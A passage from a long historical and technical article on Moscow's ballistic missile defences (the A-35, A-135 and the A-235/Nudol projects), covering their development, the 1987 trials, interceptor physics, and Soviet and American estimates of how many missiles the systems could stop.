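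Troshin portrays what followed as persecution. In September 1974 Kisunko declared the test version of the upgrade ready for joint trials with the military. The minister, Pyotr Pleshakov, instead proposed to the head of the air defence forces that work on it stop, and Kisunko appealed to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. In April 1975 Vympel's Communist Party committee reprimanded Kisunko for leading the A-35 poorly and ignoring other specialists' opinions. Votintsev was with him when Pleshakov telephoned that summer. Kisunko went to the phone smiling, hoping the minister was offering help, but Pleshakov told him that he had signed the order removing him. On 13 August 1975 Pleshakov transferred Kisunko to another institute, and Ivan Omelchenko, one of Kisunko's deputies, finished the A-35M.

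Troshin blames an old feud with the circle around Mints and Raspletin, and Votintsev also calls the affair an intrigue. Both admired Kisunko, but Votintsev had chaired the commission that rejected Kisunko's next project, Aurora, because it was not effective or reliable enough, and he credits Markov with the later growth of Soviet missile defence. Kisunko and Markov also had a real technical dispute, as Kisunko opposed several projects that Markov supported, including a two-layer defence with nuclear interceptors. By June 1975 planners had settled the purpose and timetable of the A-35's successor, and its general designer was Anatoly Basistov, whom Markov had asked to sign a letter against Kisunko. The delays and the problem of multiple warheads made Kisunko vulnerable, but the timing suggests that the dispute was mainly about who would build the next system and how.

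### Four dates for one system

Sources give dates from 1972 to 1978 for the A-35's entry into service because they refer to different milestones.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | First part of the A-35 begins trial operation |
| 1974 | Second part begins trial operation |
| 18 December 1977 | Government decree accepts the A-35M into service |
| 15 May 1978 | A-35M goes on continuous combat duty |
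| 16 January 1979 | Last two Hen House sites, Sevastopol and Mukachevo, become operational |

The first four dates come from the Votintsev volume. RBC-Ukraine also places the start of trial operation in 1974, and DefenceTalk (2008) gives the same day in May 1978 for the start of combat duty. The 1979 date comes from Podvig and concerns the early-warning network, not the A-35. Votintsev says that trial operation in effect meant the military handed the system back to industry for improvement, so the best date for a working defence is 1978.

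Even then it was unreliable. Mikhail Tyurin, who became chief engineer of the Kubinka radar in May 1977, writes in the same volume that a transmitter ran for barely ten hours between failures and that some repairs took five days. The station needed 68 working output units for its transmitters. It had 101, but 43 were damaged, and the factory could make no more than five a year. Tyurin helped draft a request for Votintsev to let the station operate temporarily with seven transmitters in each half-sector instead of the required 11 to 13. His engineers eventually raised the time between failures to 60 hours.

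The radar also produced false missile detections, about one every 500 hours during the state trials. Tyurin's team later cut that rate more than tenfold, but the most serious false alarm came from a simulation. In November 1978, six months after combat duty began, programmers at Kubinka simulated a mass American missile attack. An engineer at the corps command post had forgotten to disconnect the data link, so the main command post of the air defence forces received the simulated attack as a real one. A commission found the cause that same day. Tyurin, who received a formal warning over the incident, does not say what the officers at the main command post did in the meantime.

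## How did the A-135 system differ, and what has followed it?

The A-35 had to attack warheads in space, before the atmosphere could separate them from decoys. Its successor, the A-135, also had long-range interceptors for use in space, but added very fast short-range ones that could attack after that separation, in the last seconds of a warhead's fall.

Work on the A-135 began well before Kisunko lost his post. According to missilery.info's *Anti-missile ORS-1/53T6 of ABM complex А-135/ RTC-181 "Amur" /5G60*, the radio industry minister, Valery Kalmykov, had a group led by Anatoly Basistov start work at the end of 1968, while Kisunko was still building the A-35. By the end of 1969 the defence ministry had provisionally agreed to a two-layer system. The government ordered the A-135 on 10 June 1971, the same month it ordered the A-35M upgrade.

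### Why the second layer waits for the air

Air resistance slows a falling object at a rate of ρ*v*²*CA*/2*m*, where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the object's speed, *C* a number that depends on its shape, *A* its frontal area and *m* its mass. If a decoy has the same size and shape as a warhead but a hundredth of the mass, the air slows it 100 times as quickly at the same speed, and it soon falls behind. An attacker can make decoys heavy enough to keep up, but a missile can carry only so much weight, so heavy decoys take the place of warheads.

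The defender pays for this in time. As the American Physical Society panel estimated, the air removes the light objects only in about the last ten seconds. The short-range interceptor, the 53T6, therefore had to be extraordinarily quick. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, an enthusiast's page, describes a cone about 12 metres long that weighs 10 tonnes and reaches 5.5 kilometres a second in four seconds. That is an average acceleration of about 140 times gravity. (The page also has it reaching a height of 30 kilometres in six seconds, but at that average acceleration it would need about seven and a half.)

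Suppose the defence waits until ten seconds before impact to fire. A warhead moving at 7 kilometres a second, at 22 degrees below the horizontal, is then 70 kilometres from its target and about 26 kilometres up. A 53T6 fired from beside the target, straight back along the warhead's path, would meet it six and a half seconds later at a height of about 9 kilometres. An interceptor that accelerated at ten times gravity would meet it less than 2 kilometres up, where a nuclear explosion could cause much of the damage the attacker intended. Air resistance would slow both objects and change these figures somewhat.

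Firing at short range also makes the interceptor more accurate. The radar error that misplaced a target by some 610 metres at the A-350's full range misplaces it by only 70 metres at 40 kilometres. In April 1982 a 53T6 passed within about 50 metres of a real ballistic target at a range of 40 kilometres, according to missilery.info. With that accuracy, the interceptor could carry a much smaller nuclear charge than the A-350's, which greatly reduced the danger to people living below.

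The long-range 51T6 descended from the A-350 and had a solid-fuel first stage and a liquid-fuel second stage. According to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, it could switch targets in mid-flight. Both interceptors stood in silos, whereas the A-350 had stood in the open.

### Redesigning the system to fit the treaty

The 1971 plan was much larger than what the Soviet Union eventually built. It called for three groups of long-range interceptors, each called Amur, 600 to 800 kilometres from Moscow. Three complexes of the S-225, a separate short-range defence then in development, would be closer to the city. According to Missilery.info, this arrangement was meant to limit the damage from the defence's own thermonuclear explosions, presumably by keeping them far from the capital.

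The ABM Treaty of 1972 ruled this out because it confined the defence of Moscow to a limited area around the city. Basistov's team moved everything closer to Moscow and dropped the S-225 complexes, but kept the fast missile that the Novator design bureau had been developing for them, which became the 53T6. The defence ministry approved the new design at the end of 1973, with some criticisms.

A third version followed the treaty's 1974 protocol, which cut each side from two permitted defence areas to one. The reason this required changes at Moscow is not obvious, since the Soviet Union kept its defence area there. The ministry sent the third version back for revision in 1975, and the team finished the corrected design in 1976. The designers had spent about four years reworking the system after the treaty, and the government did not order its construction around Moscow until June 1978.

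According to the coordinates in *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, the two 51T6 sites are about 165 kilometres apart, so the 100-kilometre width that Missilery.info gives for the permitted area can't describe the finished system. The sites lie 80 to 85 kilometres from the centre of Moscow, one to the south-west and one to the north-east. These positions match two of the four finished A-35 sites, which the builders probably reused.

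The 53T6 had 68 silos at five sites. Four of the sites surround Moscow, 20 to 25 kilometres from the centre. The fifth is about 48 kilometres north of the centre and little more than a kilometre from the system's main radar, which suggests that its main purpose was to protect the radar.

Sources disagree about the number of 51T6s. Podvig (2017), in *Missile defense in Russia*, counts 16, and *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* lists eight silos at each of the two sites, which also makes 16. Missilery.info counts 32. The higher figure would bring the total to 100 interceptors, the treaty limit, so it may reflect what the Soviet Union was allowed to deploy rather than what it installed.

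### The Don-2N radar and the Elbrus-2 computers

The A-135 has a single battle-management radar, the Don-2N, which replaced the separate dishes that had limited each A-35 firing complex to one missile at a time. The Don-2N also took over tracking from the two Dunay radars.

Three radar designs competed for the role, including Kisunko's Istra-2. A team under Viktor Sloka produced the winning design, and the radar stands near Sofrino, north of Moscow. It is a pyramid with its top cut off, about 35 metres high. Each of the four sides has a round antenna 18 metres across, and together they cover the whole horizon, which the A-35's radars never did.

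The antennas are fixed, and each steers its beam electronically by shifting the timing of the signal between its many small elements. The beam can therefore jump between distant objects almost instantly, and one antenna can form 30 beams at once, according to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*. The same page gives a wavelength of 7.5 centimetres, at which an 18-metre antenna produces a beam about a quarter of a degree wide. A smaller square antenna beside each round one probably communicates with the interceptors. In experiments in 1994 and 1995, the radar detected 5-centimetre metal spheres, released from an American space shuttle, at distances of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres.

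The Don-2N did the work of several radars, which also made it a single point of failure. Its designers gave it three copies of each device, with one working, one switched on in reserve and one switched off. But a nuclear weapon that destroyed or blinded the radar would have crippled the defence, however many interceptors were left.

All this depended on computers that Soviet industry struggled to deliver. The prototype at Sary Shagan first used the Elbrus-1, which ran 15 million instructions a second. The command post near Moscow received four Elbrus-2 machines with ten processors each. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* puts their combined speed at about 1,000 million instructions a second, but mentions another source that gives half that. Even the lower figure is more than 10,000 times the speed of the M-40 that guided the 1961 interception.

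The Elbrus-2 computer reached limited production only in 1987, and its designers had to rework it to make it reliable in 1992, when the A-135 was already on trial duty. The system's operators replaced the Elbrus-2 machines with a network of newer Elbrus-90 micro servers in the early 2000s.

### What the computers did and what officers decided

The clearest evidence is missilery.info's description of the launch. After the central station receives a command to prepare the missiles, it calculates the direction in which each interceptor must turn and when to fire, then counts down to the launch. The interceptor stores the last direction it received, and its autopilot carries out the turn while the engine burns. Radio commands from the ground then steer it towards the target.

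It is less clear what officers decide. Displays in the commander's office show an engagement as it develops, but it is uncertain who gives the first command or whether anyone can halt the sequence afterwards. Only about ten seconds remain once the atmosphere has separated warheads from decoys, so an officer could hardly approve each 53T6 launch separately. The human decision probably comes earlier, when somebody enables the interceptors and leaves the launch timing to the computers.

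Switching on the radar is another such step. The Don-2N is on standby most of the time and relies on the early-warning radars to alert it. When it enters combat mode, sirens warn anyone outside to take shelter from its beams, and the site switches to its own generators.

The most important human decision may be whether to arm the interceptors, days before an attack. According to Podvig, the military reportedly keeps their nuclear warheads apart from the missiles, probably at a storage site called Borovsk-1, about 80 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Crews would fit them only in what Russian planners call a "threatening period". If so, the A-135 cannot normally stop an incoming warhead, because its interceptors are unarmed. Podvig takes this as a sign that the military has little confidence in the system. Safety could also explain it, as it did a similar practice with the A-35M.

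The evidence for this storage arrangement comes from reports rather than any official statement, but the arrangement fits what analysts believe about similar weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, have seen no sign that Russia normally fits nuclear warheads to its non-strategic launchers. However, they also note that in December 2024 President Vladimir Putin called for non-strategic nuclear forces to remain on constant alert, without making clear whether he meant the launchers or the warheads.

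### Did the trials of 1987 succeed?

The designers of the 53T6 originally put its antennas in the base, where the hot ionised gas around the missile cut off the radio link, and they lost six missiles in 15 launches. They moved the antennas forward, and communication became reliable from the 17th launch. In the first launch from a silo, in August 1979, pressure built up beneath the missile and drove it out like a piston. The missile destroyed itself about five seconds later. The builders then thickened the silo's metal lining from 7 to 32 millimetres.

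In July 1981, the team guided a 53T6 from the ground throughout its flight for the first time. In June 1982, during a large Soviet exercise, the test system fired two interceptors and stopped two missiles, one launched from Kapustin Yar and the other from a submarine. When the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, engineers had to modify the A-135 again because the Pershing's warhead could manoeuvre as it fell.

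The test system then underwent major trials at Sary Shagan from March to October 1987, and accounts of the results conflict. Missilery.info and *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* report that the system met its specification, including the ability to destroy a warhead like the Pershing II's. But Podvig, writing on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in 2012, says that the trials showed the system needed serious work, and that the defence ministry refused to accept it and returned it to industry.

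Podvig's version is more convincing. He had access to the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official who dealt with the arms industry, while the other two accounts are so similar that they probably share a source. Missilery.info also reports that the engineers then modified the system and ran another series of tests from January to July 1988, which fits Podvig's account better than its own. The test report may have declared success without convincing the ministry.

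The trials could not have proved much in any case. The team launched two 51T6s and either three or five 53T6s, depending on the source. It fired only two target missiles for the trials and tracked 36 other missiles launched for other reasons. Even if seven interceptors had all succeeded, a system that worked only 65 per cent of the time would produce that result about once in 20 attempts. The test site relied heavily on simulation for the same reason. By 1990 it had launched 56 interceptors but run 1,900 modelling cycles, some of which combined real targets with simulated interceptors.

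### In service, with one layer

State trials ended successfully in December 1989. The system then passed through several stages that sources sometimes describe as its entry into service.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| December 1990 | Military and industry begin to operate the A-135 jointly |
| 11 February 1991 | Trial combat duty begins |
| 1992 | Crews finish loading the silos |
| 17 February 1995 | President Boris Yeltsin signs a decree on restoring the system |
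| 1 December 1995 | Full combat duty begins |
| 1996 | The armed forces formally accept the system |

The word "restoring" in Yeltsin's decree suggests that the A-135 had deteriorated after the Soviet collapse. The system was not fully on duty until four years after the collapse.

The A-135 did not keep both layers for long, and has had only its short-range interceptors since the military withdrew the 51T6. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations* dates the withdrawal to 2003, and missilery.info to 2006. Podvig, whose account is the best informed of the three, also puts it at about 2006. The first missiles might have come off duty in 2003 and the last in about 2006. Age may have been the reason, as the engineers had tested the 51T6's engines for only 11 years of storage.

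The 53T6 missiles are now old as well. Production seems to have ended by 1993, and the manufacturer originally guaranteed them for ten years. The military has extended that period several times and occasionally fires a missile to check that the extension is justified.

It has also been testing a replacement, the 53T6M. According to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, the new missile has a smaller warhead and almost 50 per cent greater range and altitude. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* lists the sixth test of a new interceptor in December 2018 and further launches up to December 2022. Outside observers cannot easily tell which version flew. For example, *Russian Tests Anti-Ballistic Missile Interceptor* (Shaikh, 2020) identifies the missile fired at Sary Shagan on 26 November 2020 only as the A-135's interceptor. It is therefore unclear how many of the 68 silos, if any,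 hold the new missile.

### Defences for silos and command posts

The Soviet Union also worked on defences for targets much smaller than a city, including the S-225. The project lost its missile to the A-135 but continued until 1984. Its radar, which Western analysts called Flat Twin, went to the Kura test range on the Kamchatka Peninsula.

The S-550 probably grew out of the S-225. It was to protect single valuable sites, such as command posts, with a fast interceptor, and its designers were due to finish in 1988. The project was still under way in about 1989 but seems to have ended after 1991. A third project, Sambo, was meant to protect missile silos by throwing metal rods into the path of a warhead. In a 1985 memorandum, translated in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Soviet officials admitted that deploying either the S-550 or Sambo would be inconsistent with the ABM Treaty.

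The name Sambo disappeared from the documents in 1986, and a similar project, Mozyr, replaced it. TWZ's *Soviets Tested ICBM Silo Defense System That Showered Incoming Warheads* describes a launcher beside the silo with 80 to several hundred barrels, each holding a propellant charge and a rod-shaped metal projectile. Mozyr's sensors detected the warhead, and its fire-control system set the density and direction of the cloud of projectiles with little help from an operator. The projectiles met the warhead at about 6 kilometres a second, which gives 18,000 joules per gram, more than twice the energy per gram that System A's tungsten balls had delivered.

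A cloud of rods hits a warhead when it is almost overhead, which is too close to protect a city but can protect a silo, because a silo can survive anything short of a very close explosion. Engineers built prototypes around a simulated silo at Kura and tested them between 1985 and 1988 against warheads from real intercontinental missiles. Accounts of the tests report that the prototypes destroyed a warhead. The state trials ended in September 1991 after the money ran out.

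TWZ mentions Russian claims that Mozyr would not have broken the treaty. These claims are hard to reconcile with the 1985 memorandum, which said that a system with the same purpose, and perhaps the same method, would break it.

### A-235, Nudol and the confusion between them

Sources give at least three starting dates for the A-235, the planned successor to the A-135. The Katayev papers trace the work back to 1975, and a government decision of July 1985 called for a system ready for tests in 1995. RBC-Ukraine's *Moscow still relies on Soviet-era missile defense system, media report* (2026) says development began in 1986. Hendrickx's *Aerostat*, a study of Russian procurement and court documents, gives 1991, when the work was code-named Samolyot-M ("Aircraft-M"). The Soviet collapse then halted or slowed the work for more than a decade.

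Since then, Samolyot-M seems to have consisted mainly of improvements to the existing system around Moscow, especially the Don-2N radar. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, engineers also used the name for experiments with a non-nuclear warhead for the 53T6 missile. Those experiments probably prompted the occasional reports that the A-135 can now intercept without nuclear weapons. Podvig considers that unlikely unless the radar, software and missile were completely redesigned.

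Nudol is a different and more advanced project. It is named after a village north-west of Moscow where the A-35M had a launch site. The state-owned manufacturer Almaz-Antey became its main contractor in August 2009 and assigned Novator to build the missile, the 14A042, which travels on a wheeled launcher. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dates of Nudol ASAT tests* (2016) lists three launches in 2014 and 2015, only the last of which succeeded. On 15 November 2021 Nudol destroyed a dead Soviet satellite, Cosmos 1408, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris. Cranny-Evans's *Russia tests DA-ASAT missile* reported that the US State Department confirmed the strike that day.

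The evidence favours treating Nudol and the A-235 as separate, although many journalists equate them. Hendrickx found no convincing document that makes Nudol part of the A-235, and the missile's designation belongs to a series that Russia uses for space rockets. Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) points out that Nudol carries a conventional interceptor, which would be a major departure from the A-135. UNITED24 Media's *Russia May Be Preparing Nuclear Weapons to Destroy Western Satellites, RUSI Warns*, however, writes of the "A-235 Nudol". There is some basis for this usage, since Podvig notes that the radar at Chekhov, a rebuilt part of the A-35, serves Nudol, and that some sources use A-235 as a name for the whole effort.

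Hendrickx proposed Aerostat as another candidate for the long-range layer that Moscow lost with the 51T6. A court document describes Aerostat as a long-range complex for the missile defence of the Russian Federation. Its missile is the 106T6, a number that follows the pattern of the 51T6 and 53T6. Hendrickx also found a reference to a "Product 103T6" and wondered if it was a typing error.

Leaked factory documents describe the 103T6 as a separate complex called Svyatogor, according to *Project Nudol*, which the Ukrainian research group StateWatch published with UNITED24 Media on 30 July 2026. Novator is developing Svyatogor's missile alongside Nudol's, and the two share many parts. The documents describe Nudol as a mobile anti-satellite complex and Svyatogor as a "multifunctional" one. StateWatch suggests that Svyatogor might become a fixed layer of the A-235.

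| Project | Missile | Developer | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade of the A-135 | 53T6M | Novator | Short-range defence of Moscow |
| Nudol | 14A042 | Novator | Destroying satellites, perhaps also warheads |
| Svyatogor | 102A6 | Novator | Possibly a fixed layer of the A-235 |
| Aerostat | 106T6 | Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology | Possibly the long-range layer of the A-235 |

### Has Russia deployed the A-235?

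In September 2026 several news sites reported production figures for Nudol. InternetUA (2026) wrote in *Росія в обхід західних санкцій будує "вбивцю супутників"* ("Russia Is Building a 'Satellite Killer' in Defiance of Western Sanctions") that Russia had made 15 test missiles and carried out 13 launches by the end of 2023. The defence ministry then planned a first batch of eight operational missiles by July 2025 and another 12 by November 2026.

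InternetUA took its text from another Ukrainian site, Obozrevatel. The information originally came from *Зоряні війни Кремля* ("The Kremlin's Star Wars"), an article published the same day by StateWatch analysts Liemienov, Steblivskyi and Nastenko (2026). All the reports therefore depend on one set of leaked documents and on StateWatch, which campaigns for tighter sanctions on the factories involved.

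The figures are still plausible. The 13 launches account for all but two of the 15 missiles, and InternetUA says those two went to the military for trial operation. The number of launches also fits outside observation, as Hendrickx counted at least ten test flights by the end of 2020 and others followed in 2021. The two batches, however, are only plans, and the reports don't show that either reached the military. The second deadline has only just passed, and Russian factories have missed many such dates.

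Military Watch Magazine (2026), in an article that the Russian site InoSMI translated in June, makes the much stronger claim that the A-235 has been on combat duty since 2019, after successful tests from a mobile launcher in 2018, and has replaced parts of the A-135. The article gives no evidence, and it acknowledges that the range it gives has not been officially confirmed. The 2018 tests were almost certainly of Nudol. If the leaked documents are genuine, the ministry did not expect its first production batch of Nudol missiles until six years after the supposed deployment.

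Ten days before the InoSMI translation appeared, RBC-Ukraine reported that the Ukrainian defence site Defense Express had reached the opposite conclusion, that Moscow still relies on the A-135 and the A-235 remains in development. This is much more likely. In 2017 the chief designer of Russia's early-warning system promised a layered national missile defence by 2025. At the end of 2026 the modernised radars are operating and the military may have a few Nudol missiles, but the only interceptors known to be defending Moscow against intercontinental missiles are the short-range ones in the A-135's silos.

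## How many missiles could the Moscow systems have stopped?

In a secret 1985 memorandum that Vitaly Katayev kept among his papers, Soviet officials gave very low figures for how many missiles the Moscow systems could stop. They wrote the key figures in by hand, as was normal in secret documents.

| System | Long-range missiles it could stop | Pershing II missiles it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| A-35M, then in service | 1, from some directions | Up to 6 |
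| A-135, then unfinished | 1–2 "modern and prospective" intercontinental missiles | Up to 35 |
| A-235, due for tests in 1995 | 8–12 "complex ballistic targets" | Up to 40 |

The Pershing II was the easier target because it arrived more slowly than an intercontinental missile and carried only one warhead.

In the middle column, "one missile" probably means one warhead and the decoys around it, not a missile carrying ten warheads to ten different places. The A-235's figure is a number of "complex ballistic targets", which Podvig reads as warheads that may be accompanied by decoys. The A-35M's figure also fits General Rodionov's account, in which the command centre could direct all eight firing complexes at a single target of this kind. A "target" could occasionally have been more than one warhead, because some of the warheads aimed at Moscow might have flown close enough together for one nuclear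 explosion to destroy several.

Comparing the columns suggests that the A-135 was limited by its ability to tell warheads from other objects. It had 84 or 100 interceptors, depending on the source, enough to fire two or three at each of 35 Pershings. Yet it could stop only one or two modern intercontinental missiles. Each of these apparently took as much of the defence's capacity as 18 to 35 Pershings, presumably because it released many objects that the radar could not rule out as warheads. For the A-235, the equivalent falls to between three and five Pershings. Its designers expected it to stop only five more Pershings than the A-135, so the main improvement they hoped for was probably in recognising decoys.

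Soviet officials had little reason to understate what their weapons could do, and the A-135 figure may even be too high. They recorded it two years before the 1987 trials, after which the defence ministry sent the system back to industry. Podvig points out that the figure is also based on a full set of interceptors. The A-135 has since lost its long-range ones.

### Too many targets

A defence can fail through saturation, when too many objects arrive at once, or through exhaustion, when it has fired all its interceptors.

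If the A-35 fired two of its 64 interceptors at each object in case one failed, it would run out after 32 objects, even if every interceptor worked. Eight missiles would therefore be enough to exhaust it if each presented the radars with four credible objects, such as one warhead and three decoys.

If the interceptors are imperfect, a smaller attack could get warheads through. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, two fired at the same warhead have a 91 per cent chance of destroying it. The chance of stopping all eight warheads is then only 47 per cent.

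Even fewer objects could have saturated the A-35, because each of its eight firing complexes could engage only one target at a time, for about two and a half minutes. If all 32 objects had arrived within that time, 24 would have got through while the system still had unused interceptors. Reloading would not have helped much. *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, an American intelligence estimate from late 1967, put the reload time at about 30 minutes, roughly the entire flight time of an intercontinental missile.

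The Pentagon did similar sums for real weapons. In *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), Colonel A. Wood of the defence secretary's office listed how many long-range interceptors each type of American missile could use up. Dividing the A-35's 64 interceptors by his figures gives the number of missiles of each type needed to exhaust the system.

| Missile | Interceptors absorbed, without penetration aids | Interceptors absorbed, with penetration aids | Missiles needed to exhaust 64 interceptors |
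|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | 1 | 9 | 64, or 8 with aids |
| Minuteman III | 3 | 15 | 22, or 5 with aids |
| Polaris A-3 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Poseidon | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The Polaris A-3 carried three warheads but counted as one target, presumably because they fell close together. Poseidon had no penetration aids and relied on its many warheads. By Wood's figures, the 16 Poseidons on one submarine could have used up 160 interceptors, two and a half times as many as the A-35 had.

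A defence can use fewer interceptors by firing one at a target and firing again only after seeing a miss. *Soviet Strategic Defenses*, a US intelligence estimate from late 1972 that the State Department later published, estimated that the 64 launchers could deal with about 45 objects this way, including decoys. About 70 per cent of the interceptors would have to destroy an object to achieve this.

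But checking whether an interceptor has destroyed its target takes time. The agencies put the interceptor's range at 300 nautical miles (556 kilometres), well above O'Connor's figure of 350 kilometres. A warhead that survived an interception at that distance would reach the launcher about 80 seconds later. A second interceptor, fired immediately and averaging 2 kilometres a second, would meet the warhead about 125 kilometres from the launcher, leaving hardly any time for a third.

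### Decoys, chaff and jammers

In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published an article in *Scientific American* on low-cost ways for an attacker to weaken a missile defence. Both had worked on nuclear weapons, but they used only unclassified information. Their methods included decoys, chaff, jammers and nuclear explosions that black out radars, according to Unredacted's *Missile Defenses Then and Now*. They wrote mainly about American plans for a missile defence, but the same physics applied at Moscow.

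The simplest decoy is a metal-coated balloon. It doesn't have to look like a warhead, because the attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon too, so that only balloons are visible to the radar.

A large enough explosion might destroy a whole group of objects. American analysts in 1967 thought that the A-35's interceptor could destroy a warhead at least 9 to 19 kilometres away, and gave about even odds that it could do so at 46 to 185 kilometres. If the higher range was right, counting one or two interceptors for each object underestimates the defence. But at 46 kilometres the X-rays from a one-megaton explosion deliver only about 12 joules per square centimetre, compared with 1,000 at 5 kilometres, so the warhead would have had to be fragile or the explosion much larger. An attacker can also spread the objects out. Two that separate at 10 metres per second are 12 kilometres apart after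 20 minutes.

Chaff needs even less weight to imitate a warhead. A thin wire reflects radar waves best when it is half a wavelength long, which for the A-35's Dunay radars was about 5 centimetres. By a rough calculation, a kilogram of aluminium wire 0.025 millimetres thick can be cut into about 15 million such pieces. Even if it took 100 pieces to match a warhead's echo, the kilogram could imitate 150,000 warheads. In practice, the pieces spread into a long cloud, and the defender knows only that the warhead is somewhere inside it.

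A jammer is a small transmitter that hides a warhead's radar echo in noise. Its signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, whereas the echo weakens with the fourth power, so at long range even a weak jammer's signal is stronger than the echo. The radar can pick out the warhead only once it is close, when little time remains to intercept it. Wood nevertheless thought American planners were unlikely to rely on jamming, because its success depended on details of Soviet electronics that they might not learn without fighting a war.

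American intelligence agencies never agreed on how well Soviet radars could distinguish warheads from other objects. In the interagency estimate *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (CIA, 1982), the CIA's analysts thought it highly unlikely that the systems then deployed or in development could do so. The Defense Intelligence Agency and Army intelligence thought it was possible. Air Force intelligence said suitable techniques might exist, but nobody knew whether the Soviet Union was using them.

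The Katayev memorandum supports the sceptics. Its estimate that the system could stop one or two missiles already took into account 68 short-range interceptors, designed to be launched after the atmosphere had stripped away the light decoys. Soviet officials evidently did not expect this second layer to solve the decoy problem, perhaps because heavier decoys would survive longer in the atmosphere.

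### Radar blackout

A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere knocks electrons loose from the air. A passing radar wave shakes these electrons, which collide with air molecules and turn the wave's energy into heat. If there are enough free electrons, the ionised air reflects the wave instead, like a sheet of metal.

Radioactive debris from an explosion in space creates another obstacle for radar besides the fireball. The debris gives off fast electrons, which spiral along the Earth's magnetic field until they hit denser air about 60 kilometres up and ionise it too. At Moscow's latitude the field lines run steeply downwards, so the ionised patch would form roughly beneath the explosion. A radar near the city would then have to detect the next warhead through it.

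Ionised air absorbs long radio waves much more than short ones, with absorption growing roughly as the square of the wavelength. The Hen House early-warning radars used wavelengths 15 to 20 times those of the Dunay radars, so ionised air that absorbed 3 per cent of a Dunay's signal would have left a Hen House with about a thousandth of its signal, or less. An attacker could have blinded the early-warning network first, leaving the radars around Moscow to find many objects with little warning.

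Wood did not think the United States should count on blacking out the radars with nuclear explosions. The attacker has to explode warheads in the right places at the right moments, and of the American warheads then planned, only those on the Minuteman III could be set off early for this purpose. Moscow had so few interceptors that blackout might not have been much more efficient than exhausting them. But the A-35's interceptors could cause blackout too, so every successful interception could have made the next one harder.

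### Blind sides and exposed radars

The memorandum's phrase "from some directions" reflects how the A-35 was built. The original plan had 16 launch sites, four in each quadrant around Moscow. *Recent Developments in the Moscow ABM System* (1968), a CIA memorandum that the State Department later published, reported that the builders had abandoned the south-eastern quadrant in early 1964 and later stopped work on four more sites, leaving eight. The large tracking radars also had gaps in their coverage.

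The first Hen House radars faced north and north-west, but a submarine in the Mediterranean could fire at Moscow from the south. As of 1967, American analysts had found no radars that could cover all the directions from which Polaris submarines might attack. They said the northern Hen Houses could not detect an attack from the rear. Later Hen Houses and the A-135's all-round radar reduced this gap in coverage.

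An attacker could also destroy the radars first. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council Staff*, a US assessment of the half-built A-35 from May 1966, put this weakness first. It called the radars "extremely soft", meaning that they could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion, and noted that the launchers also stood in the open. Both of the Hen House radars it discussed were far beyond the range of the interceptors that depended on them. According to the 1967 estimate, the firing complexes could probably have kept fighting without outside radars, but not against a very large attack.

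In 1989 the Pentagon's annual report *Soviet Military Power* concluded that an attack could saturate the A-135, and that relying on a single battle-management radar made the system "highly vulnerable to suppression", as quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. American war planners targeted such radars. The defenders could have used interceptors to protect the radar, the Don-2N, but that would have left fewer for the city.

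### Why the estimates differ

Nearly every American assessment held that a determined attack would get through. Keeny expected each American missile to present the defence with 7 to 21 separate objects by about 1970, and thought that a very small number of missiles would probably overwhelm it. If the defence fired one interceptor at each object, 4 to 10 missiles would exhaust the 64 launchers he could see under construction, and 7 to 19 would exhaust the 128 then planned. CIA analysts wrote in 1968 that even the original plan could not have coped with a determined attack. In 1987 Lawrence Woodruff, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear forces, told Congress that a small number of Minuteman missiles with "highly effective chaff and decoys" could penetrate the newer system.

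The estimates appear contradictory. The historian Steven Zaloga, whom Unredacted cites, called the A-35 "hopelessly inadequate" because it could handle only six or seven missiles. American agencies estimated in 1972 that it could handle 45 objects, and in 1982 they credited the future A-135 with stopping "some tens" of American warheads. The Soviet figures are one missile for the A-35M and one or two for the A-135.

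Much of the difference comes from what each writer counted. Zaloga's number is close to the design goal of six to eight missiles, which the Union of Concerned Scientists considers plausible for 1959, when an intercontinental missile carried one warhead and few if any decoys. If the agencies' 45 objects included 7 to 21 from each missile, as Keeny expected, they came from about two to six missiles. The "some tens" of 1982 were warheads of existing types, which the agencies' detailed comparisons assumed came without penetration aids. The closest Soviet figure, 35 Pershings, agrees quite well with that American estimate.

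The one real disagreement left is between the American estimate that the original A-35 could deal with 45 objects and the Soviet officials' estimate that its improved version could stop six Pershings. The American figure seems to depend on the number of launchers. The Soviet figure is closer to the number of firing complexes, which limited the system more than the number of launchers did. Soviet officials also knew how often the equipment broke down.

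As Wood explained, American planners also had a reason to err on the side of overestimating the defence. If they assumed that it would fail while Soviet leaders believed that it would work, the United States would build too few weapons to deter them. The opposite mistake would only waste money. Wood concluded that planners should assume a working defence unless they were virtually certain that Soviet leaders also expected it to fail. Because deterrence depended on Soviet confidence in the system, estimates made on this principle do not show how well it would really have worked, which is what a historian wants to know.

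Even a much larger defence would have made little difference to a full attack. Wood tested the American forces planned for 1976 against a high projection of Soviet defences, with about 650 working long-range interceptors, ten times as many as the A-35 had launchers. In his scenario, the Soviet Union struck first with all its forces. Almost 2,900 American missile warheads reached the outer defences, and the retaliation killed 44 per cent of the Soviet population, or 41 per cent if the penetration aids failed. If the Soviet defence had not worked at all, the toll would have been only about one percentage point higher. These results depend on how many American weapons survived the first strike, and Wood's other assumptions were fairly pessimistic about that.

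### What no test could settle

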